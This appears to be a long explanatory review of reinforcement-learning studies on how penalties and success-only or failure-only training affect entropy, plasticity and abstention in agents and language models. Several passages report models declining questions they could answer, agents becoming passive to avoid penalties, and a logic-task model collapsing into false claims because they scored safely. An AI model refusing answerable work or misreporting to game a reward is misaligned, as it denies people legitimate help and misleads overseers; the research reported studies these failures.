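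The remedy has two parts. First, training starts with all the attempts and narrows gradually, to the worst 41% halfway through and the worst 5% after 80% of the training steps. Second, a sampler makes harsh conditions more common, here by raising the chance of a guard and the size of the payment. Greenberg and colleagues also tested each part alone. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned from its successes but settled on the short path, because guards were rare enough for that path to look good. With only the harsher conditions, it still did not recognize the benefit of the long path. The agent trained with both parts learned to take the long path.

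The same method worked better than standard CVaR training in two other tasks. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, and α was 1%. The new method reduced the cost in the worst 1% of attempts by 28%. The agent with standard CVaR training stayed so far back that it did worse than an ordinary agent even on the worst attempts, the only ones it was trained to improve.

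The other task comes closest to a test of flexibility. An agent decided how many servers to run for a website that had rare, sudden peaks in demand. After standard CVaR training, it ran eight servers at all times. With the new method, it normally ran five and added more when a peak arrived. Caution alone can't explain the first agent's rigidity, which came from how it was trained, because both agents aimed to improve the worst cases.

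These experiments used very small networks, and the maze agent's had no hidden layer. The remedy requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real road. Even so, the experiments show that an agent can become inflexible because its training discards its successes.

### When the task changes

The server agent handled peaks without further learning because peaks had occurred in training. When the task itself changes, an agent usually has to revise what it has learned, and a past penalty can slow this down.

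Suppose someone builds a bridge over the lava. Crossing it is now worth 0.5 points and the usual detour is worth 0.2, but the agent's estimate for stepping onto the bridge is still −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues used on the lava grid, each crossing closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value, so the estimate passes 0.2 after 28 crossings. But until then, the agent crosses only when exploring. If it picks one of four moves at random a tenth of the time, it steps onto the bridge about once in 40 opportunities, so 28 crossings take about 1,120 opportunities. If the old penalty was 50, it needs 49 crossings, or about 1,960 opportunities.

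A lost reward is much easier to notice. If the agent's preferred route drops in value from 0.5 to 0, the agent gets new evidence every time it takes that route, and its estimate falls below 0.2 after nine attempts. This asymmetry would produce something like the perseveration that Sharp and colleagues found in people, who kept avoiding a circle after it became harmless. The asymmetry doesn't require a penalty, since an agent will also neglect any option it wrongly believes is slightly worse than its favourite. A large penalty lengthens the delay because the estimate starts further from the truth. A separate fear network has the same weakness if the agent never returns to the place the network predicts is dangerous.

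The network may also have lost some of its plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish two forms of this loss. A network may no longer fit new training data well, or it may fit the data but do poorly on new examples. One proposed cause is dormant neurons, which no longer contribute to the network's output. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every input, the neuron also stops receiving learning signals and may never recover, though researchers can reset it. Other proposed causes include growing weights and the optimiser, which updates the weights using running averages that may still reflect the previous task.

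Tests of plasticity may exaggerate its loss because they usually switch tasks abruptly, for instance by giving every image a new random label. Liu and Mou found that networks kept their plasticity for longer when each task blended into the next. Their networks learned from labelled examples without rewards or penalties, so the result may not carry over to agents. But it suggests that an agent's recovery time depends on how suddenly its task changed as well as on how it was trained.

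A link between penalties and dormant neurons is conceivable. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that weak gradients, meaning weak learning signals, are a primary cause of dormancy. An agent whose attempts all turn out the same has advantages close to zero, and therefore weak gradients. This applies equally to a cup robot that always stands in the corner and an agent that wins every game. On this account, a penalty would reduce plasticity only by making the agent's results uniform, and success could do the same. Researchers could test this by training identical agents under each of the robot arm's two reward schemes, changing the task, and comparing how long the agents take to recover.

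Lee and colleagues try to keep the learning signal strong by multiplying all rewards by a slowly growing factor. At a rate of 2% per 100,000 steps, rewards are 22% larger after a million steps. Because the agent's stored experiences keep their old rewards, recent experiences also have more influence on what it learns. On 30 Atari games, this method improved performance by 11.5% over the same agents with fixed rewards. On eight simulated control tasks, the improvement was 18.5%, or 35.2% when the method adjusted the rate during training.

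Two mechanisms could explain these gains. Larger rewards produce larger gradients, which might keep neurons active, and the extra weight on recent experience might help an agent keep up with its own changing behaviour. Lee and colleagues say only that the larger gradients may contribute. Many agents train with an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so would cancel most of a slow increase in gradient size. For those agents, the weight on recent experience seems the more likely explanation.

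Reward inflation multiplies penalties by the same factor as rewards, so these gains don't show whether penalties are worse for plasticity. Reward inflation could even make some agents narrower. For the control tasks, Lee and colleagues mainly used soft actor-critic, which also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If that bonus stays fixed while the rewards grow, it matters less, and the policy's entropy should fall. Some versions of soft actor-critic avoid this by adjusting the bonus to hold entropy near a target.

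## Language models trained only on their failures or only on their successes

Agents in games and control tasks usually learn from rewards and penalties together, so it is hard to tell which of the two made them narrow. Researchers can separate the two more easily in language models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in right solutions and lowers the probability of those in wrong ones, and researchers can leave out either step.

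### Learning from half the signal

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already specialised in maths, and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem. In success-only training, each right solution counted as +1 and wrong ones had no effect. In failure-only training, each wrong solution counted as −1 and right ones had no effect.

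Other copies learned from both successes and failures by two standard methods, GRPO and PPO. GRPO calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the eight solutions from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight are right, each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. PPO compares the reward with a prediction from a second network. Zhu and colleagues also tried a mixture that weighted successes a tenth as much as failures.

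They then tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new MATH problems and on two American contests, AIME 2025 and AMC23, giving it 256 attempts at each problem. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

| Learned from | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
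| Both (PPO) | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, successes at a tenth | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

These results are evidence against the hypothesis that punishment narrows a model. Failure-only training raised pass@1 about as much as the other methods did, without lowering performance at 256 attempts. Success-only training made the model more reliable on the first attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On MATH, it was already behind the original model at four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%). Entropy stayed near its original level in failure-only training, dropped quickly in success-only training, and declined more gradually when the model learned from both.

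The evidence that failure-only training preserves variety is stronger than the evidence that it adds any. At 256 attempts, the failure-only model tied with the original on MATH and AMC23. It led only on AIME 2025, by two of 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, so a high pass@256 there may partly reflect varied guesses.

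The failure-only model also had fewer failures to learn from as its accuracy rose. That can't be the only reason it kept its variety, because its pass@1 improved about as much as the success-only model's. Comparisons with PPO and GRPO are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues added a term to those two methods that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering or answer more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see whether training would bring out ability it already had. On MATH, failure-only training reached 94.0% pass@1 and 98.0% pass@64, close to the reasoning mode's 94.5% and 97.8%. GRPO did equally well. Success-only training lowered pass@k on both MATH and AMC23.

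### Why the two halves differ

In the calculation with three actions, both halves had the same effect on average, so something else must explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the two reward schemes differ by a constant. Success-only training gives 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, while failure-only training gives 0 and −1. Sun and colleagues' robot arm, trained with the same two schemes, also learned better with the negative one. Subtracting the average reward normally cancels the constant, but Zhu and colleagues had to skip that step because training on only successes or only failures would otherwise have given every solution an advantage of zero.

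Suppose a model knows two correct methods for a problem and uses each half the time. It makes eight correct attempts and happens to use the first method in five of them. Failure-only training changes nothing, because no attempt failed. Success-only training reinforces all eight solutions, and with a step size of 1, averaged over the attempts, the first method's probability rises to 56%. Nothing pulls it back towards 50%. Over many batches, chance can move the probability close to 0% or 100%. The model then hardly ever uses one of the methods, so training has narrowed its behaviour on a problem it could already solve.

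Zhu and colleagues also argue that penalising a token shifts its probability to alternatives that were already fairly probable. An entropy bonus, by contrast, raises the probability of every unlikely token, including nonsensical ones. However, penalising a token that was already rare mostly raises the probability of the most likely token.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by multiplying the advantages of the most likely or least likely 20% of tokens by 5 or by 0.2, separately for right and wrong solutions. Punishing likely tokens more strongly raised entropy, while punishing unlikely tokens more strongly lowered it. Stronger reward had the opposite effects. All four results agree with the calculations for small steps.

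In practice, punishing likely tokens seems to have the larger effect. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems and kept only the positive or only the negative advantages. Entropy per token was 0.015 with positive advantages alone and 0.88 with negative advantages alone. Ordinary GRPO, with four updates per batch of solutions, gave 0.018. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy loss. They argue that a model samples likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly make those tokens more likely and punishments mostly make them less likely.

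GRPO doesn't learn from problems where every attempt succeeds, so random drift on those problems can't explain this result. The same drift could still occur among the correct solutions to problems where only some attempts succeed.

Jin and colleagues also found that punishment could narrow the model. GRPO normally stops lowering a token's probability once it is about 20% below its value when the model wrote the solution. Of the limits they tried, raising this to 28% reduced entropy the most, while tightening it to 12% kept entropy higher.

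A model can learn without losing entropy. In another run, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus.

### Other models and other questions

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and found that the benefit of learning only from failures depends heavily on the model. To train on both successes and failures, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes alone or failures alone improved the model's training score, but less than training on both did. Failure-only training matched DAPO on pass@32.

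The second model had learned from worked solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training it only on its failures or only on its successes made it worse, and it kept getting worse as training continued. Failure-only training lowered its training score more than success-only training did, but left it more accurate on the AIME problems that Tang and colleagues used for validation. They take this as a sign that learning from failures helps a model generalise, although the validation problems were still contest maths.

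The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had no specialised training in reasoning. Success-only training made its solutions shorter and shorter until it guessed answers without working. Its score dropped sharply at first and later recovered. Under failure-only training, the score fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated punishment keeps moving probability away from likely tokens and, with no reward to identify the good alternatives, some of it ends up on irrelevant ones.

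These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when failure-only training ran for hundreds of steps, and they prevented the decline by including successes at a tenth of the weight. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and made up to 16 updates from each batch of solutions, compared with four in the earlier study. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch amplify the existing trend in entropy, whether it is falling or rising. The longer training and heavier reuse may therefore explain part of the damage, but they can't explain why the same training helped one model and harmed another.

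Questions without a single right answer need a different way to separate successes from failures. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and had it write four answers to each. An answer counted as a success if its reward was at least the average of the four, so a decent answer could count as a failure if the other three scored higher on average. The reward combined correct format, overlap in wording with a reference answer, relevance to that answer, and the quality of the model's reasoning as judged by another language model.

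Entropy again fell in success-only training and rose in failure-only training, but neither method gave better answers on every measure. On a set of general medical questions, the failure-only model scored higher for overlap (0.194 against 0.147) and relevance (0.792 against 0.688), while the success-only model scored higher with the language-model judge (0.783 against 0.544).

Zeng and colleagues interpret the lower overlap and relevance scores as signs of a narrower range of answers, but both scores measure closeness to a reference answer, so a model could score well by giving the same good answer every time. A better measure of variety is how much a model's score improves when it gets several attempts. On a second set of questions, about urology, taking the best of eight answers raised the overlap score by 0.034 for both models. By this measure, the failure-only model's extra entropy didn't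 make its answers more usefully varied.

The three studies of weighting agree that failures should count for more than successes, but differ on how much more. Of the ratios Tang and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best. Zeng and colleagues favour giving successes a fifth of the weight, and Zhu and colleagues used a tenth.

### When punishing failures suppresses successes

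A maths solution is a single piece of text, while an agent that shops online or does household tasks takes a series of actions and sees the result of each. Its failed attempts can be nearly identical to its successful ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that the internal representations of successful and failed attempts overlapped heavily in such tasks, and more than in other language-model tasks.

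This overlap can make training lower the probability of an attempt that it has just rewarded. For each attempt, there is a direction in which changing the network's weights would make that attempt more likely, called its gradient. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the gradients of two attempts, a training step changes the log-probability of attempt *i* in proportion to

Σⱼ *A*ⱼ(*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ),

where *A*ⱼ is the advantage of attempt *j*. The product *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ is large when the two gradients point the same way, and similar representations tend to increase it.

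Suppose a shopping agent makes four attempts, two successful with an advantage of +1 and two failed with an advantage of −1, and every gradient has length 1. The first success used the same searches as both failures and differed only in the last click, so its gradient has a dot product of 0.7 with each of theirs. The second success took an unrelated route, so its gradient has a dot product of 0 with that of the first. The first success gains 1 from its own reward and loses 0.7 for each failure, a net change of −0.4, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

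Li and colleagues observed the pattern that this mechanism predicts. Early in training, the agents learned the required format for their actions, and entropy fell. The log-probability of correct attempts then declined, and entropy rose sharply. Failed attempts interfered with correct ones more strongly just before each rise than after it. Once the attempts became more varied, they overlapped less, so the log-probability of correct attempts could recover. The agents then settled on similar attempts again, and the cycle repeated.

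The variety that appeared during these surges was mostly unhelpful. Agents repeated sentences more often and chose product features that weren't on the page. Some of these habits persisted and accumulated over later cycles.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues added a term to training that pushed the representations of successful and failed attempts apart. One Llama model's success rate had collapsed to 0% under ordinary training, and it rose to 79.69% with the added term. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2.81 percentage points on household tasks. The improvement supports their explanation, although the term may have helped in other ways. These agents learned from successes and failures together, so the experiments don't show how training only on failures would affect them.

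Punishment can also harm training that keeps reusing old attempts. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates on one batch of solutions, instead of the usual four or so. With the usual limits on how far probabilities can move, the model stopped improving early. With looser limits, it learned well at first and then collapsed.

They tracked the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the solution. Before a collapse, the average ratio for tokens in failed solutions fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Training kept penalizing old mistakes that the model would already almost never repeat.

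Training stayed stable when Tian and colleagues removed the tokens that came after the most heavily suppressed ones in the same failed solution. The model still collapsed when they removed only the most suppressed tokens, so those weren't the direct cause. Suppose one step of a failed solution has become 20,000 times less likely, and a later token, given everything before it, is 0.9 times as likely as before. GRPO gives the later token's penalty a weight of 0.9. But the model now reaches that point only a 20,000th as often, so a weight that accounted for this would be 0.000045. The large penalties change shared parameters to correct behaviour in situations that now rarely arise.

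To prevent the collapse, they discarded any failed solution that contained such a token. With this rule, training on old solutions matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two-thirds as long. The model could therefore keep learning from most old failures. The collapse occurred only with both very old samples and loose limits, so it is not evidence that ordinary penalties have this effect.

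### Useful variety or noise

A model's outputs can have high entropy without being useful. Pass@k is a better measure of useful variety because it counts only correct answers, but most of these studies measured it on the kind of problem the model had trained on. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested on competition maths, as did Tang and colleagues when they compared training only on failures with training only on successes.

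Jin and colleagues did test new domains. They trained their models only on maths, then had them write computer programs and follow instructions with precise requirements, such as a set length or format. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy and pass@64, both in per cent.

| Learned from | Maths | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 20.4 / 68.3 | 3.6 / 30.1 | 22.7 / 80.5 |
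| Positive advantages only | 42.3 / 67.7 | 10.9 / 33.5 | 28.2 / 71.6 |
| Negative advantages only | 42.7 / 73.5 | 3.6 / 26.5 | 33.7 / 62.1 |
| Both (GRPO, four updates) | 45.0 / 71.3 | 12.4 / 34.6 | 29.8 / 70.4 |

On maths, the model trained only on negative advantages had a higher pass@64 than the one trained only on positive advantages, as expected from Zhu and colleagues' results. Outside maths, the positive-only model had the higher pass@64. In programming, training only on positive advantages tripled single-attempt accuracy, while training only on negative ones left it unchanged. Jin and colleagues compared 19 trained versions of the model, and only the one trained on negative advantages alone had a lower pass@64 in programming than the original.

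On instruction-following tasks, the negative-only model had the highest single-attempt accuracy and the highest entropy of any version, yet its pass@64 was 18 points below the original model's. Across all the versions, entropy and pass@64 tended to rise together on maths but had a weak negative relationship in the two new domains.

This is the best evidence in these studies that learning only from failures can make a model less adaptable, but it isn't strong, because it comes from one original model and two new kinds of task. Noise may explain the programming result, since one stray token can stop a program from running, whereas a maths solution can still be correct despite an odd phrase. Training on both halves also lowered pass@64 on instructions by 10 points, so some of the loss probably comes from training only on maths.

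Counting new phrases has the same problem as measuring entropy, because garbled text also contains many new phrases. Tang and colleagues measured what share of the short word sequences in a model's solutions had never appeared earlier in training, and they call producing new sequences "discovery". The share was highest with failure-only training and lowest with success-only training.

Models trained on both their successes and their failures can have higher entropy and also perform better in new domains. Tang and colleagues designed a method that gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right solutions and to likely tokens in wrong ones, then gradually removes the extra weight. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way on maths, and its entropy stayed higher than with DAPO. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 50.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 33.8% in programming. These figures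 may be somewhat too high, because for every method they reported results from the point in training with the best average on the same tests.

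## Language models penalised for wrong answers and unwanted actions

A maths model that loses a point for every wrong solution can avoid the loss only by solving the problem, because a blank answer also counts as wrong. Many language models can instead say "I don't know". If that answer carries no penalty, a model can avoid losing points without getting any better, just as the cup robot avoided penalties by standing still.

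### When an answer is worth the risk

Developers who want fewer made-up answers can score a model +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues recommended grading of this kind in 2025, because a test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance rewards guessing. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

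*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold that dates back to Chow's work in 1970. The model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if λ = 1, more than 75% if λ = 3, and more than 90% if λ = 9. At λ = 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

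A model that followed this rule would be cautious without being narrow, because it would decline the hard questions and still answer the easy ones. Training doesn't reliably produce such a model.

### Whether the model improves before it stops answering

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering every problem scores the same as declining every problem when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 2.34 (0.701 = 0.299λ). They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties around this value, with two runs each at the smallest and largest penalties and one each at the other two. The last column shows how many of 500 new problems the model declined after training, compared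 with 2% before.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of break-even | Threshold for answering | Problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

At the largest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two smallest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been below the threshold. It was more selective at a penalty of 2.93, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of the eight attempts and 1% of the rest.

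Surprisingly, the model in the run at 2.93 kept answering even though answering lost about 0.18 points per problem at first. It did so because it got better at maths. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 75%, and from then on answering gained points on average. Declining hard problems would also raise this accuracy, but accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with the smallest penalty, where the models declined almost nothing. At the largest penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, below the 90% needed for answering to gain points, and the models stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

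Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, in which attempts have to improve before they disappear. The cup robot lost the same race.

They tested the idea more directly on a logic task that had no negative rewards. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. Claiming that it followed earned 0.6 points, even without a valid proof. Saying that it didn't follow earned 0.62 to 0.83 points in the runs described here, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting work. So when the conclusion didn't follow, falsely claiming that it did was the safe option, as "I don't know" was in the maths task.

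Control runs replaced the program with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, as often as the untrained model's work had been valid. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the program's reward rose as the work improved. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine matched pairs of runs in which the safe option had the higher reward at first. With the program, five runs ended mostly honest, two ended in between and two collapsed into false claims, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

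As with the cup robot, this can happen without any negative rewards. It is enough that a safe option earns more reward than the difficult action does at the model's current skill. The maths task has the same structure, because adding λ to every score makes abstaining worth λ points without changing any advantage.

The collapse mainly narrowed the models' behaviour. Internally, they still distinguished between problems whose conclusion followed and those whose conclusion didn't. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a random pair of problems, one of each kind, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

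If the problem is that attempts disappear too early, training could start with generous payoffs and tighten them later. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that started with a harsh payoff fell to between 4% and 15% honest answers before ending at 20% to 47%. Three other runs started from a single model that had first been trained with rewards only for verified work, and they ended at 78% to 82% under the same harsh payoff. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this schedule on abstention.

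### Why a silent model tends to stay silent

Developers usually add a term to the training objective that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. This penalty should keep the model answering, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why it can fail.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* is a score computed inside the network. Its expected reward is σ(*v*) times the average gain from answering, (1 + λ)*q* − λ. When *v* changes slightly, the reward changes at the rate

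σ′(*v*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ], where σ′(*v*) = σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)).

The factor σ′(*v*) is close to zero when the model almost never answers. This makes sense because a model that answers one question in a million gets almost no evidence about whether answering increases its reward.

The safeguard normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the original score was *v*₀, the divergence pulls *v* back with a force of σ′(*v*)(*v*₀ − *v*), multiplied by whatever weight the developers choose. The distance *v*₀ − *v* grows as the model falls silent, but σ′(*v*) shrinks much faster. For a model that started at *v*₀ = 2, the numbers are:

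| Score *v* | Chance of answering | σ′(*v*) | Pull towards the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| −12 | 0.0006% | 0.000006 | 0.00009 |

The KL term is also a weak deterrent. In this example, a model that never answers has a divergence of about 2.1, which at a typical weight of 0.01 lowers its reward by about 0.02 points per question.

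The fading pull alone doesn't explain why a model declines questions it can answer. Questions also share parts of the network. If each had a separate score, the score for an easy question would never fall, and Che and colleagues prove that the model would follow the threshold rule closely. Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%, and the model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. A change that lowers every score therefore gains points on average, and the model stops answering the easy questions along with the hard ones. By the time the model no longer loses points on the hard questions, σ′(*v*) is close to zero for the easy ones too.

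The average reward rises throughout this process, from about −1.3 towards 0, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement. A model that answered only the easy half would average about 0.22.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts training. Once answers are rare, a group of eight attempts contains at most one. After the division, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%. Training therefore pushes the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time, even though the penalty was meant to stop such guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, so their runs didn't have this problem.

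To test the account, Che and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on trivia. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points. The model had to begin each response with a token for answering or a token for refusing, which let them measure its exact probability of answering. On 500 new questions of the kind it usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

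In control runs with the reward signal removed from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that failures on the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

A model that stops answering can start again. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and then answered about one question in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65.

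Training can also escape much earlier, as it did in the GSM8K run at a penalty of 2.93. Answering everything lost points at first, which is one of the conditions for collapse in Che and colleagues' account, but the model improved in time. Practice may help more with arithmetic than with trivia, since it can't supply facts the model never learned. Che and colleagues also note that other researchers have reduced false answers with λ = 1 without runaway refusal. They suggest the models in those studies may have been accurate enough to gain points on average by answering. Their own tests restricted the first token and used questions chosen to make answering everything lose points, so it is unclear how often the collapse would happen with free-form refusals and ordinary training data.

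### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' fix is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. After training, developers withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).

A reported confidence *c* scores 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is highest when *c* equals *q*, the true chance of being right, and its slope is 2(*q* − *c*). If a model reports 0 on questions it gets right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8. The training signal is therefore strongest where the report is most wrong, whereas with abstention it was weakest in the corresponding case.

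The confidence score alone would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76 points, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness with a weight above 1. They used a weight of 2, which raises the first model's average to 1.56 and leaves the second's at 1.

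After the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way on the same mixture of questions, the share of easy-group questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80% in three runs, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model, again in a single run, answered 98% of the easy group by the end. In both cases, a linear classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that models can learn to state their confidence reliably in words.

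This scheme still deducts points for overconfident mistakes, but the model can no longer avoid the loss by declining to answer questions, so it keeps getting practice at answering them.

### Penalising an agent's actions

Agents that use computers or make phone calls can fail in ways that a reward for the final result doesn't capture. One might resolve a billing dispute by calling someone outside business hours, for example. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, propose penalising such actions while still rewarding the outcome. (Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistants make phone calls and deal with customer service on people's behalf.)

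In one of their experiments, a penalty clearly caused inaction. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. One version of the training penalised steps that produced an error and gave no reward for anything else. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors most easily by attempting nothing. Three versions that gave only rewards kept working in every run. A version that combined the penalty with a reward for progress collapsed in two runs and reached a 100% success rate in the third.

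Li and Shi penalised only errors, so a model could avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues, who found that a model can learn well from its failures alone, also deducted a point for blank answers. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database, and never a lack of progress, since an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
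- Keep a reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the right action during training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't easily game whatever earns the penalty or credit.

Adding an outcome reward isn't enough if the agent never earns it. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a proof and all of them fail. In two, it tries something and loses a point for an error. In the other two, it gives up at once. The average reward is −0.5, so giving up has a positive advantage (+0.5), as standing still did for the cup robot. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for all four attempts.

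When Li and Shi combined penalties with the other parts of their method, the agents didn't become passive. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method averaged 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, versus 3.71 for a model trained only on outcomes. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, versus about 4. Success rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. These figures are averages over five runs of each kind. The full method rewards good actions as well as penalising bad ones, so the penalty may not be responsible for the extra activity. Both models failed about nine times in ten, so the experiment also can't show whether penalties would limit a capable agent.

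The need for examples was clearest in a task with a hidden condition. Before changing a protected file, an agent had to read another file and request access, or the change would silently fail. Agents trained only with rewards never succeeded, even when the prompt stated the rule. A single demonstration raised the success rate to 100%.

Li and Shi also tested whether the model could judge its own violations. On a customer-service task, the model caught every violation, and only about 6% of its reports were false, yet an agent penalised using those reports never succeeded. Penalties from a fixed program worked better but were still unreliable. Success averaged 33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

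Penalties also caused inaction on an airline customer-service test. General rules, such as confirming before making a change, had little to do with whether the agent met the customer's request, and the agent learned to follow them by making no changes at all. Li and Shi also used rules taken from the airline's actual procedures, which they phased out early in training. These rules avoided the inaction but did no better than training on outcomes alone. The result fits poorly with Li and Shi's general advice to use penalties for rules that don't affect success. A likely explanation is that such a penalty is safe only when the agent can already find a way to do the task within the rules.

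### Penalising tool calls

Ordinary reward can also create habits. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, describe agents that learned to use a search engine or run Python code even for elementary arithmetic. Their training rewarded right answers and did not penalise tool calls, so the agents had no incentive to work without tools.

The obvious way to reduce excessive tool use is to penalise each call. In their discussion of earlier work, Chen and colleagues argue that a strong penalty early in training may stop a model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. This is plausible, since a model that still uses tools badly would be penalised for every call and gain little from it. But they don't test it directly, which would require comparing early and late penalties.

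Their own method adjusts the charge to the difficulty of the question. If *d* is the share of attempts that fail, a right answer with *k* more tool calls than the most economical right answer has its reward multiplied by

*d* + (1 − *d*)e^(−β*k*),

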